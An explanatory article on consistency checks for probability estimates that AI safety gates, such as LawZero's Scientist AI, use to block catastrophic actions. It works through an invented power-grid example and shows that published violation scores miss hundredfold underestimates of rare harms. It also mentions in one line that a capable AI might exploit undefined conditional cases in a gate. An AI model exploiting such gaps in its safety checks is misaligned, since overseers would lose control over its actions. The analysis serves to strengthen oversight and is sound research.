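# Limits of consistency checks for rare catastrophic harm predictions

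## Harm estimates, safety gates and consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to logically related questions fit together as probability theory requires. If a model gives tomorrow a 30% chance of rain and an 80% chance of staying dry, at least one answer must be wrong, and we can tell this before we know tomorrow's weather. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for models whose answers people cannot grade, either because the model outperforms them or because the truth is not yet available. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, later built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

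Several AI safety proposals would let an AI system act only if a predictive model gives a low enough probability that the action would lead to a catastrophe. Catastrophes are so rare that there may never be an outcome to check this probability against. Checking whether the model's answers agree with each other is therefore one of the few tests available before the system acts.

### The gate rule

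The probability comes from a world model, meaning a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, including statements about what would follow from an action. Its harm estimate is the probability it gives that a particular action leads to a specified catastrophe. A safety gate is a rule that blocks the action when the harm estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Write x for the context, a for the proposed action, H for the catastrophe, C for the threshold and q for the probabilities that the world model states. The gate blocks a when

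q(H given x, a) > C.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study this rule as an alternative to exhaustive testing. Nobody can test an AI system in every possible context, but estimating the risk of one proposed action in one context may be feasible. They ran several versions of the rule on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with uncertain payoffs, and any payoff above a set level causes an "explosion" that ends the episode. The simplest version averages the harm probability over all the theories still under consideration, giving more weight to theories that fit the data better, and compares the average with C. Others replace the average with a cautious upper bound. One version uses the true probabilities, which no real gate could have.

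Even the cheating version had frequent explosions at C = 0.1. An episode lasts up to 25 choices, and if each has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 choices is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The threshold limits the risk of a single action, so whoever sets it has to consider how many actions the gate will pass.

The best-known plan for such a gate is Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how it would guard another AI. The system would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold would be stricter when the estimate is uncertain. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua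 Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing the design. LawZero has C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

LawZero's recent formal version of the gate, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares a future in which the system releases an answer with one in which it stays silent. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more. A rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds about 4.6 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 1% to roughly 50%. Unlike a fixed threshold, which depends on the resulting level of risk, this rule depends on the factor by which the odds of harm grow. It also assumes that silence is the safe option.

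To illustrate the comparison, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The world model estimates a 55% chance that the procedure works and a 30% chance that releasing this figure causes harm, so the user gets no prediction. Both rules depend equally on the harm estimate being right. The example below uses the fixed threshold, which is simpler.

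Developers have already built related gates for language-model agents, though for everyday harms. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without such gates on digital office work and simulated household tasks. On the office tasks, letting predictions block actions raised the safety score of GPT-5.6-Terra from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 and lowered its task completion from 89.8 to 85.2. Across the four models tested, the amount of text processed per task rose about sixfold. On the household tasks, safety rose for some models and fell for others.

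### A grid update that should not pass

The following case and its numbers are invented. It resembles an example that Lu and Bengio (2026) use in *AI Safety* to explain Scientist AI. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the gate evaluates the chance that the patch interrupts an essential service.

An AI agent that maintains an electricity grid proposes an update to the grid's control software. H is a blackout that lasts more than three days and affects at least a million people. The world model's harm estimate is 1 in 1,000,000. The operator has set the threshold at 1 in 100,000, so the gate lets the update through. The true probability is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate and ten times the threshold.

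The update will either cause a blackout or not, so "true probability" needs a definition here. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines it as the probability of harm under the theory that actually generates the data, which the world model can only approximate.

An estimate like the one for the grid update is a dangerous underestimate because it is below the gate's threshold while the true probability is above it. Many errors are not of this kind. If the true probability had been 5 in 1,000,000, the estimate would have been wrong by a factor of five, but the gate would still have given the correct result. An estimate of 1 in 50,000 for a harmless update would block it needlessly but would not cause a blackout. An estimate of 9 in 1,000,000 is a dangerous underestimate if the true probability is 11 in 1,000,000, although few forecasters would call that a large mistake.

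### Why outcomes cannot validate the estimate

Weather forecasters can check their 30% rain forecasts by collecting hundreds of them and counting the wet days. The grid operator cannot check its blackout estimates this way because blackouts are too rare. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000 per update, a run of 1,000 equally risky updates would cause no blackout about 90% of the time, and the clean record would seem to support the model. It would take about 30,000 such updates to have a 95% chance of seeing even one blackout. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the threshold, the operator would need about 300,000 updates in a row without a blackout.

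A better scoring method does not help much. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the correct estimate beats an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 by only about 0.00000001 per update on average. One blackout more or less would outweigh that difference in any record an operator could realistically collect.

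These figures also assume thousands of updates with the same risk, but real updates differ. The gate itself removes some of the evidence, because nobody learns what a blocked update would have done. Fluri and colleagues note the same problem in criminal justice, where nobody can verify a prediction that a suspect will reoffend once that suspect is in jail.

Past events offer a partial substitute, but Paleka and colleagues point out that a language model's training data may contain the answers, and that some kinds of question, such as those about pandemics before 2020, lack suitable past events.

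High overall accuracy can mislead even when harms are common enough to count. Zhao and colleagues scored seven models' risk predictions against recorded agent runs and found that a model could be fairly accurate and still miss many risky actions. Most actions were harmless, and recognising those was enough to keep accuracy high. For the grid, a model that always predicted "no blackout" would be right 99.99% of the time.

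### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

"The model's probabilities are good" can mean at least three things, and a consistency check bears directly on only one of them.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as forecast. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Where outcomes are available, the Brier score measures accuracy by how close the forecasts are to those outcomes. A single harm estimate is accurate if it is close to the true probability.

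Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, and four forecasters each estimate the probability of rain and the probability of no rain for every day.

| Forecaster | Rain | Dry | Coherent? | Rain forecasts calibrated? | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% every day | 70% every day | Yes | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% every day | 10% every day | Yes | No | 0.57 |
| Cleo | 100% on the wet days, 0% on the others | 0% on the wet days, 100% on the others | Yes | Yes | 0 |
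| Dan | 30% every day | 80% every day | No | Yes | 0.21 |

Ben's forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other but are the worst of the four. Ada and Cleo are both calibrated, but only Cleo can tell which days are likely to be rainy. Dan gives the same probability of rain as Ada, but his probability of no rain is 80% when it should be 70%. Someone who saw Dan's two numbers without the weather record would know that one was wrong, but not which.

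Calibration has another weakness for a gate, because it describes a group of forecasts, while a gate is applied to one action at a time. For example, a world model might give a harm estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 to each of a million actions, when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 for 5,000 of them and 1 in 2,000,000 for the rest. The expected number of catastrophes is about one, as the estimates imply, so the model is calibrated over the whole group. But the estimates for all 5,000 riskier actions are dangerous underestimates at the grid operator's threshold.

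LawZero draws a similar distinction with the word "honest". In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, an honest world model is calibrated and does not adjust its answers to influence outcomes, but it can still be wrong if it has too little data. Their safety argument does not cover harm from such mistakes. A world model that had never learned how a certain control system fails could be honest in this sense and still let the grid update through.

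### De Finetti's theorem

An exact test for coherence goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 identified probabilities with betting prices. On this view, someone who gives an event probability q should accept either side of a bet that costs q times the stake and pays out the stake if the event happens. A Dutch book is a finite set of bets at such prices that gives someone betting against the person who stated the probabilities a profit in every outcome. De Finetti's theorem is that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them. This is a different result from his theorem on exchangeable sequences, which often goes by the same name.

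The grid example shows how a Dutch book works. Suppose the world model assigns a probability of 3 in 1,000,000 to a blackout that starts with a software crash, 2 in 1,000,000 to one that starts with an operator's error, and 1 in 1,000,000 to one that starts in either way. Assume that no blackout starts in both ways. For each of the three events, a bettor can buy or sell a bet that pays $1 million if the event happens. At the model's prices, the bettor sells the first two bets for $3 and $2 and buys the third for $1. If a blackout starts in one of the two ways, the bettor pays out $1 million and collects $1 million. If none does, no bet pays out, and in both cases the bettor keeps $4.

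The other half of the theorem rules out a Dutch book against coherent answers. If some probability distribution produces all the prices, every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any finite combination of the bets. No such combination can win in every outcome, because its expected gain would then be positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Kemeny and Lehman with independent proofs of this half in 1955.

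A tester of world models can use Dutch books without settling whether they show that a person is irrational. Philosophers have argued about that at length, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the objections that people can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and could with luck end up on the winning side. The tester uses the bets only to find out whether any probability distribution fits the model's answers. If none does, the answers cannot all be the true probabilities. One difficulty from the debate also applies to testing. A bookmaker can exploit only the logical relations he knows about, and a tester likewise has to know how two questions are related to check whether the answers to them are consistent.

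### The checks

Testers cannot check everything a world model could say for coherence, so they work with small groups of questions. Fluri and colleagues define a consistency check by two relations. If the first holds between the questions, the second must hold between the true answers, even if nobody knows what those answers are. If the model's own answers break the second relation, at least one of them is wrong. In their example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whether or not the first estimate is accurate.

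For forecasts, Paleka and colleagues add that the second relation must hold for correct probabilities as well as for the eventual yes-or-no outcomes. The table lists eight of their ten checks. E, F and G are events, and q is the probability that the world model outputs.

| Check | How the questions relate | What the answers must satisfy | Example from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | One denies the other | q(E) + q(not E) = 1 | The blackout happens; it does not |
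| Paraphrase | E and F mean the same | q(E) = q(F) | "More than three days"; "more than 72 hours" |
| Consequence | E implies F | q(E) ≤ q(F) | Out for over three days; out for over one day |
| And | Two events and their conjunction | max(q(E) + q(F) − 1, 0) ≤ q(E and F) ≤ min(q(E), q(F)) | The software crashes; the backup fails; both |
| Or | Two events and their disjunction | max(q(E), q(F)) ≤ q(E or F) ≤ min(1, q(E) + q(F)) | The software crashes; the backup fails; at least one |
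| Conditional | An event, a second event given the first, and both | q(E) × q(F given E) = q(E and F) | A crash; backup failure given a crash; both |
| Chained conditional | The same with a third step | q(E) × q(F given E) × q(G given E and F) = q(E and F and G) | A crash; then backup failure; then an outage of over three days |
| Total probability | An event, with and without a second event | q(E) = q(E given F) × q(F) + q(E given not F) × (1 − q(F)) | The blackout, with and without a storm that week |

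The two checks missing from the table are further equations for "or". One requires that q(E) + q(F) equal q(E or F) + q(E and F). The other requires that q(E or F) equal q(E) + q(F and not E).

Some checks constrain the answers more than others. The negation check determines one probability from the other, while the "and" check often allows a wide range. If a crash and a backup failure each have probability 1 in 1,000, the "and" check accepts any probability from zero to 1 in 1,000 for both together. The conditional check does not constrain q(F given E) when E has probability zero, because both sides of the equation are then zero whatever value the model gives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this as a security problem, since a capable AI might exploit such undefined cases, and recommends that the gate refuse questions whose premise is close to impossible.

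A single violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent would require ruling out violations across every group of related questions, which Fluri and colleagues describe as hard for most properties. They chose relations that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accepted that this would find fewer errors.

A violation does not show which answer is wrong. Suppose the world model estimates the probability of the three-day blackout at 1 in 1,000,000, and the probability of a blackout lasting more than one day, for the same million people, at 1 in 2,000,000. Every three-day blackout also lasts more than one day, so the answers fail the consequence check. Either raising the second estimate to 1 in 1,000,000 or lowering the first to 1 in 2,000,000 would satisfy the check. But both estimates are far too low, because the three-day blackout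 alone has a true probability of 1 in 10,000. The gate would still let the update through after either change.

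## Writing checks that can expose an underestimate

The grid model's two blackout estimates failed the consequence check only because its one-day estimate was even lower than its three-day estimate. If the one-day estimate had been 1 in 1,000, the pair would have passed, even though the three-day estimate was still a hundred times too low. To catch an error like this, a tester has to choose questions whose answers could show that the harm estimate should be higher.

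### The direction of a check

When the harm H implies a more common event Q, the consequence check puts a ceiling on the harm estimate, so even an estimate of zero passes. A check can expose an underestimate only when the model's other answers imply a floor above its stated estimate. The table applies this to the grid update, where H is now a three-day blackout within a year of the update.

| Extra question | What coherence requires | Answers that would contradict a harm estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
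|---|---|---|
| A more common event Q that the harm implies | q(H) ≤ q(Q) | Only a lower answer for Q, which would not suggest that the harm estimate is too low |
| A specific pathway P that implies the harm | q(H) ≥ q(P) | 1 in 100,000 for such a blackout starting with a software crash |
| A chain of steps that ends in the harm | q(H) ≥ the product of the steps | 1%, 5% and 20% for three successive steps |
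| The harm in a shorter period with the same start | q(H) ≥ q(H in the shorter period) | 1 in 50,000 for the first week |
| The harm with and without another event E | q(H) = q(H given E) × q(E) + q(H given not E) × (1 − q(E)) | 1 in 1,000 given a severe storm, and 2% for the storm |
| The complement | q(H) = 1 − q(not H) | 99.99% for no such blackout |

The last two rows are equations, so they can reveal either an overestimate or an underestimate. The "and" check also sets a lower bound, but that bound is zero for events as rare as the software crash and the backup failure.

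Language models break rules that set a minimum probability. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven older models on claims of uncertain truth, each with a more specific and a more general version. When asked directly for probabilities, the models on average rated the general version more likely than the original in 72% of pairs, but rated the specific version less likely than the original in only 58%. Ties counted as failures. The difference may arise only because the specific versions were closer in probability to the originals than the general versions were.

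A newer model made similar mistakes less often than people did. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 which candidate would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. They told it to answer as each of 553 survey participants and to give first impressions. GPT-5 rated "A or B" less likely than A alone or B alone in 18.7% of its answers about "A or B", compared with 57.5% for the human participants. A world model that makes this mistake rates a blackout from any cause as less likely than a blackout from one particular cause, and a pathway question would expose the mistake.

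### A pathway to the blackout

The grid operator's tester suspects that the update could send a fault to the controllers, the devices that open and close the grid's switches. The tester asks the world model three questions, each on the assumption that the operator installs this update:

- How likely is it that a fault reaches the controllers? The model answers 0.01.
- If a fault reaches the controllers, how likely is it that the protection system fails to isolate them? The model answers 0.05.
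- If both of these happen, how likely is a blackout that lasts more than three days and affects at least a million people? The model answers 0.2.

By the chained conditional rule, the probability that all three events happen is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The blackout is one of the three, so it must be at least this likely. This figure is the blackout's implied probability, meaning the one calculated from the model's answers to other questions. It is a hundred times the stated harm estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, so at least one of the four answers is wrong. It is also ten times the gate's threshold.

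Anyone who keeps the harm estimate now has to find a combined hundredfold error in the other three answers. The error could be in one step, or each step could be about 4.6 times too high. In the second case, a fault would reach the controllers in about 1 in 460 updates, protection would fail 1.1% of the time, and a lasting blackout would follow 4.3% of the time.

Engineers can debate the estimates for individual steps. Few people have any basis for choosing between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the whole event, but a protection engineer may well know whether protection fails in 5% of faults or in 1%. Some steps can also be checked against records. If the estimate for the first step is right, 1,000 similar updates should produce about ten faults, and a log showing none would be strong evidence against it. Such a fault is a precursor, an event that can lead to a catastrophe and is common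 enough for its frequency to be observed. To check the second step, engineers could inject 200 faults into a test system, where a 5% failure rate would produce about ten protection failures. The third step is harder to check because the evidence comes from simulations and the few occasions when protection has failed on a real grid.

The tester also has to choose a pathway that accounts for enough of the risk. In Freedman and Toni's example of a useless specific claim, left-handed people have slightly higher IQs than right-handers and are also more than twice as tall. Any reasonable model gives this a probability near zero, so the check against the IQ claim alone passes and reveals nothing. A pathway in which a meteorite hits the control room would be uninformative for the same reason.

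An underestimate is harder to catch when the risk is spread over many pathways. If the true risk of 1 in 10,000 came from 200 separate, equally likely pathways, each would have a probability of 1 in 2,000,000. A model could assign the correct probability to every pathway, estimate the overall risk of harm at 1 in 1,000,000, and still pass every single-pathway check. Only a check that adds up the pathway probabilities would reveal the error.

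### Checks over time

The tester can also set a floor by asking about shorter periods. A blackout in the first week after the update is also a blackout in the first year, so the first-year estimate must be at least as high as the first-week estimate. The tester can get a higher floor by splitting the year into twelve months and asking for the probability that the first such blackout starts in each month. If the model gives 1 in 2,000,000 for every month, no single month contradicts a first-year estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, but the twelve answers add up to 6 in 1,000,000, which does contradict it. The monthly answers can be added even if the months are not independent, because the first blackout can start in only one of them.

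In an early check over time, Fluri and colleagues in 2023 asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo what the men's 100-metre sprint record would be in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The record cannot get slower, so predicting a slower time for a later year is an error whatever the true times turn out to be. The test's 50 questions also covered other sports records and running totals such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest.

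The violation measure compared the order of the forecasts with the order of the years, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete reversal. GPT-4 scored above 0.2 on 16% of the questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 42%. These figures cover all the questions, not only those about sport. They exclude small errors, since swapping two neighbouring years in an otherwise correct series scores only 0.05. Random variation between answers did not fully explain the violations. When Fluri and colleagues repeated some questions six times, they found a case in which no choice of values from within GPT-4's ranges would have put the forecasts in the right order.

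The sports test used quantities, but a gate relies on probabilities. *EveryQuery* (2026) describes a test of probabilities from a model that predicts whether a medical code will appear in a patient's health record within a given period. The probabilities rose with the length of the period, as they should, for 98.5% of the patient and code combinations in one dataset and 87.5% in another. The test ignored decreases of up to 0.001, which is sensible for common diagnoses but ten times the true probability of the blackout.

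In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used the same idea without the time element. They gave GPT-5.1, with access to web search, chains of questions in which each event implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The model sometimes gave the implied event a lower probability than the event before it. These reversals averaged about 1.9 percentage points across neighbouring questions, with correctly ordered pairs counted as zero.

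### Faults in the questions

A check is valid only if its questions have the logical relation the tester intends, and small changes of wording can break that relation. One paraphrase in Fluri and colleagues' test turned "at least 100 deaths" in a conflict between the United States and China into "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties usually include the wounded, so a model may be right to give the second version a higher probability. Paleka and colleagues took a question from a forecasting site about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The deadline in the title is "before 2030", but the detailed criteria allow a landing up to the end of 2030. A paraphrase based on the title would cover a year less than one based on the criteria.

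Such slips matter more when the harm is rare. Suppose the tester writes the complement of the grid blackout as "no blackout lasts more than three days", forgetting the million-person threshold, and long blackouts affecting fewer people have a probability of 1 in 1,000. A perfectly accurate model would answer 99.89% to the faulty question, and the tester would infer a 0.11% probability of the catastrophe. That is eleven times the true value of 1 in 10,000, so the model's correct direct estimate would look like a serious underestimate.

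A pathway question can fail if it defines the final outcome too broadly or omits the action being assessed. If the last step of the grid pathway mentions only "a blackout", the product is a lower bound on the probability of any blackout, not of the catastrophe. If the questions leave out the update, the answers may reflect the grid's ordinary risk and give no information about the update.

Adding up the probabilities of overlapping pathways produces false alarms. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 6 in 100,000 to a catastrophic blackout that involves a software crash, 6 in 100,000 to one that involves an operator's error, and 5 in 100,000 to one that involves both. The first two numbers add up to 12 in 100,000, but the probability of a blackout that involves at least one of these causes is 7 in 100,000, because the sum counts the shared cases twice. The tester can avoid the double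 counting by asking about "an operator's error without a software crash".

Sets of cases that cover every outcome exactly once seem to be especially hard to write. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write their related questions and a language model judge them. The judge rejected 1 of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains and 35 of 404 sets of cases. They then read 50 approved groups of each kind and found no faults, which puts the fault rate for each kind below 5.8% with 95% confidence. That limit is low enough for testing a model that often breaks the rules. But if a model broke them in only 1% of groups, faulty questions could cause most of the apparent violations, and someone would have to read every group that the test flagged.

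Conditional questions can hide a real underestimate as well as suggest one that doesn't exist. If the world model gives zero probability to a fault reaching the controllers, no answer about the later steps can produce a violation. The tester then has to check whether the zero is justified, for example by asking whether past updates have ever caused such a fault.

The model may also ignore the word "if" and give the probability that all the events so far happen together. In the grid example, it would answer 0.0005 instead of 0.05 to the second question and 0.0001 instead of 0.2 to the third. The product would fall to 5 in 10 billion and the violation would disappear. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), by Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar, includes a prompt that guards against this. It asks about a stock's returns several years ahead, tells the model not to set aside any probability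 for the stock's delisting, and repeats the condition in the question: "Conditional on the stock's survival through that horizon".

A gate asks for the harm estimate on its own, so it is safer to ask the related questions separately too, without showing the model its other answers. Imannezhad and colleagues found that GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 100%. But GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could always see its answer for one candidate when it gave its answer for the other. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 each question separately, and the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). The two studies also differ in other ways, so seeing earlier answers may not explain the whole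 gap.

### Unpacking

Even well-written pathway questions can produce a violation when the harm estimate is right, because the answers about the individual pathways may be too high. People tend to judge an event more likely when they see a list of the ways it could happen than when they see it described as a whole. Psychologists call this effect unpacking, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of the numbers language models assign to probability words, cites it as a long-documented finding.

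Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained unpacking in 1994 with support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support, s. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

"A blackout from a software crash, a storm, an operator's error or any other cause" brings more to mind than "a blackout", so it has more support, although both descriptions cover the same event. The formula also predicts that judgments of an event and its complement add up to one, since the two fractions share a denominator. When the possibilities are split into three or more separate cases, the judgments should add up to more than one. This is because people compare each case with all the others lumped together, and the others have less support that way than they would if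 named individually.

If a world model behaved like this, the grid violation could have two explanations. The question about the whole blackout might not have led the model to account for the controller fault, making its harm estimate too low. Or spelling out the pathway might have made it overestimate the probability of each step. Support theory does not settle which estimate is more accurate.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested for these patterns in two AI systems in September 2026. Jev is a commercial model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model. The 160 test items came from two public datasets. For 100 items, the system had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For the other 60, it had to decide whether passages from a medical study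 supported a yes, a no or no clear answer to the study's question.

Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, they asked which label was right. The results below for Qwen use the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

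| Measure (average over items) | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three answers to "is it X?" | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "Is it Y or Z?" minus the separate answers for Y and Z | 0 | −0.137 | −0.041 |
| "Is it Y or Z?" minus "is it not X?" | 0 | −0.050 | −0.063 |
| Size of the gap between 1 and the sum of "is it X?" and "is it not X?" | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items, as support theory predicts for people. But neither system showed the unpacking effect, which predicts a higher probability for "Y or Z" than for "not X" because "Y or Z" names the individual cases. Both systems gave "Y or Z" a lower probability.

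Jev's results show that overestimating the parts of an event can look like underestimating the whole. Its answer to "is it Y or Z?" was on average 0.137 lower than the sum of its separate answers for Y and Z. A tester who saw only this gap might conclude that Jev underestimates the combined event. Li and colleagues could locate the error because exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent answers must average one third for a single label and two thirds for a pair. Jev's answers were on average 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for pairs. The two overestimated single labels therefore account for 0.094 of the gap, about two thirds, and the underestimated pair accounts for the rest. Nobody knows the correct average for a blackout, so a tester cannot work out how much each error contributes to the gap.

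Qwen's single-label answers were too low by 0.095 on average. A pathway check on a model with this tendency would set the floor too low and might miss a real underestimate.

The gaps also depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they asked Qwen to write its probabilities out instead, the average gap for negations fell from 0.293 to 0.122, and the two answers tended to add up to more than one rather than less. Jev's yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers for the same label differed by 0.09 on average. A tester should therefore ask the related questions in the same format that the gate uses for its harm estimate. The study used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the gaps may reflect sensitivity to wording more than a failure of logic.

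The study's probabilities averaged one third or two thirds, and nobody knows how such errors change when the probabilities are small. If a model added Jev's excess of 0.047 to every step of the grid pathway, its estimates would be 0.057, 0.097 and 0.247 instead of the correct 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The product would be about 14 times too high, which would still not explain a hundredfold gap. The rarest step would contribute the largest part of the error, which is another reason to build pathways from moderate probabilities.

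A habit of giving round numbers could have a larger effect. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities, 5% and 95% made up 70% of its 960 answers. If a model answers 5% for every unlikely step, multiplying its answers for three such steps gives 1 in 8,000, however safe the action is. The grid operator's tester can check for this by asking the same three questions about an update that only changes the colours on the operators' screens. If the three answers again multiply to about 1 in 10,000, the original violation is poor evidence that the harm estimate was too low.

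## Whether the test would notice an error at one in a million

The grid pathway implied a blackout probability a hundred times the stated harm estimate. A person comparing the two numbers would see the problem at once, but automated tests run thousands of checks. A program gives each set of answers a violation score that measures how far they are from satisfying the check, and a high enough score counts as a failure. Under three published scoring methods, the hundredfold gap would barely raise the score.

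The complement check is the simplest example. Let p be the stated harm probability and r the one implied by the complement, or one minus the model's probability of no such blackout. Suppose the world model gives 1 in 1,000,000 for the blackout and 99.99% for no such blackout. Then p = 0.000001 and r = 0.0001, which is the true probability. The formulas and pass marks below come from the papers. The results for rare harms are derived from those formulas and do not appear in the papers.

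### The arbitrage score

Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets against the forecaster. A bookmaker with fixed, inconsistent prices could lose any amount, so they use an automated market whose price moves as the trader buys. A trader who raises the price of an event from one probability to another earns the difference between their logarithms if the event happens. The arbitrage score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome. For the complement check it is

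−2 ln(√(pr) + √((1 − p)(1 − r))).

The score is zero when p equals r, and a score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. A model that gives an event 50% and its complement 60% scores about 0.01.

For small probabilities, √(1 − p) is close to 1 − p/2, so the expression inside the logarithm is close to 1 − (√p − √r)²/2. Because ln(1 − x) is close to −x for small x, the score is approximately

(√p − √r)².

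In the grid example, √p is 0.001 and √r is 0.01, so the score is 0.009², or 0.000081, which is less than a hundredth of the pass mark. A stated estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 would fail the check only if the implied probability reached about 1%, ten thousand times the stated one.

Two probabilities that are both below about 1% always pass the test. For any small r, the score is highest when p is zero, where it equals −ln(1 − r), and it reaches 0.01 only when r is 0.995%. A world model could therefore pass with a stated harm estimate of zero and an implied probability of 1 in 200.

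The trader's best strategy is to move both prices to about 1 in 100,000, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. If the blackout happens, the trader gains about 2.3 on one question and loses about 2.3 on the other. If it does not happen, the trader makes money only from price changes of less than 0.01 percentage points, so the guaranteed profit is tiny even though one price is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

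Switching to a conditional check would not help, because Paleka and colleagues' formula for that check is the same, except that the product of the first two answers replaces r.

### The frequentist score

Paleka and colleagues' second score compares the gap between the answers with the noise that a consistent forecaster might produce. They picture a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports the fraction of runs in which the event happens. Separate batches of runs would give slightly different fractions. For the complement check, the score is

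|p − r| / √(p(1 − p) + r(1 − r) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model answers 0% and 100%. The pass mark is 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster that uses 400 runs.

The grid answers score about 0.003, roughly a fortieth of the score needed to fail. The three-step pathway from the previous section, which also implies a probability of 1 in 10,000, scores about the same. Any two probabilities below about 1.7% pass the test, however much they differ.

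The assumption of 400 runs limits the test more than the added 0.001 does. A forecaster with 400 runs would usually see no blackout whether the probability was 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000, so the score does not distinguish the two. The added 0.001 is ten times the true blackout probability, but removing it would raise the score for the complement check only to 0.0099 and lower the 1.7% limit only to 1.6%. To flag the grid answers, a tester would have to remove the 0.001 and also set the pass mark for a forecaster with about 69,000 runs.

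### Arbitrage profit

*Dutch Books for Language Models* returns to fixed prices but limits the bettor's total stake to 1. The largest guaranteed profit is then the smallest amount by which the answers must change to become coherent, measured by the answer that changes most.

For the complement check, that amount is half the gap between p and r, because each answer can move halfway. In the grid example, it is 0.0000495. A bettor with total stakes of $1 million would be certain to make about $50.

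Models in the paper were asked for answers to four decimal places, and that rounding alone can create a profit of up to 0.00005. The grid violation is no larger than this. It is also small compared with the inconsistency of current models. The most coherent of the paper's 15 models had an average profit of 0.0021 on questions about the next day's stock returns, about 40 times the profit from the grid answers.

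### Differences and ratios

Paleka and colleagues remark that the arbitrage score is more sensitive when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which is correct if the probabilities differ by a fixed number of percentage points. Their remark is consistent with the table, which shows that this does not hold for a fixed ratio.

| Stated p | Implied r | Arbitrage score (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist score (fails above 0.129) | Arbitrage profit | Difference in log-odds |
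|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.086 | 0.328 | 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.245 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.094 | 0.005 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000081 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 4.6 |

The gap is ten percentage points in both of the first two rows, but the arbitrage score is more than eight times as high in the second. This difference is an intended improvement on the measures in Fluri and colleagues' earlier work, most of which depended only on the size of the gap.

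In each of the last two rows, the implied probability is a hundred times the stated one, but the arbitrage score is a hundred times lower in the last row. If the implied probability r is k times the stated probability p, the score is approximately p(√k − 1)², so for a given k it shrinks in proportion to p. A hundredfold gap fails the test only if the stated probability is above about 1 in 8,000, so it would pass at the grid operator's threshold of 1 in 100,000.

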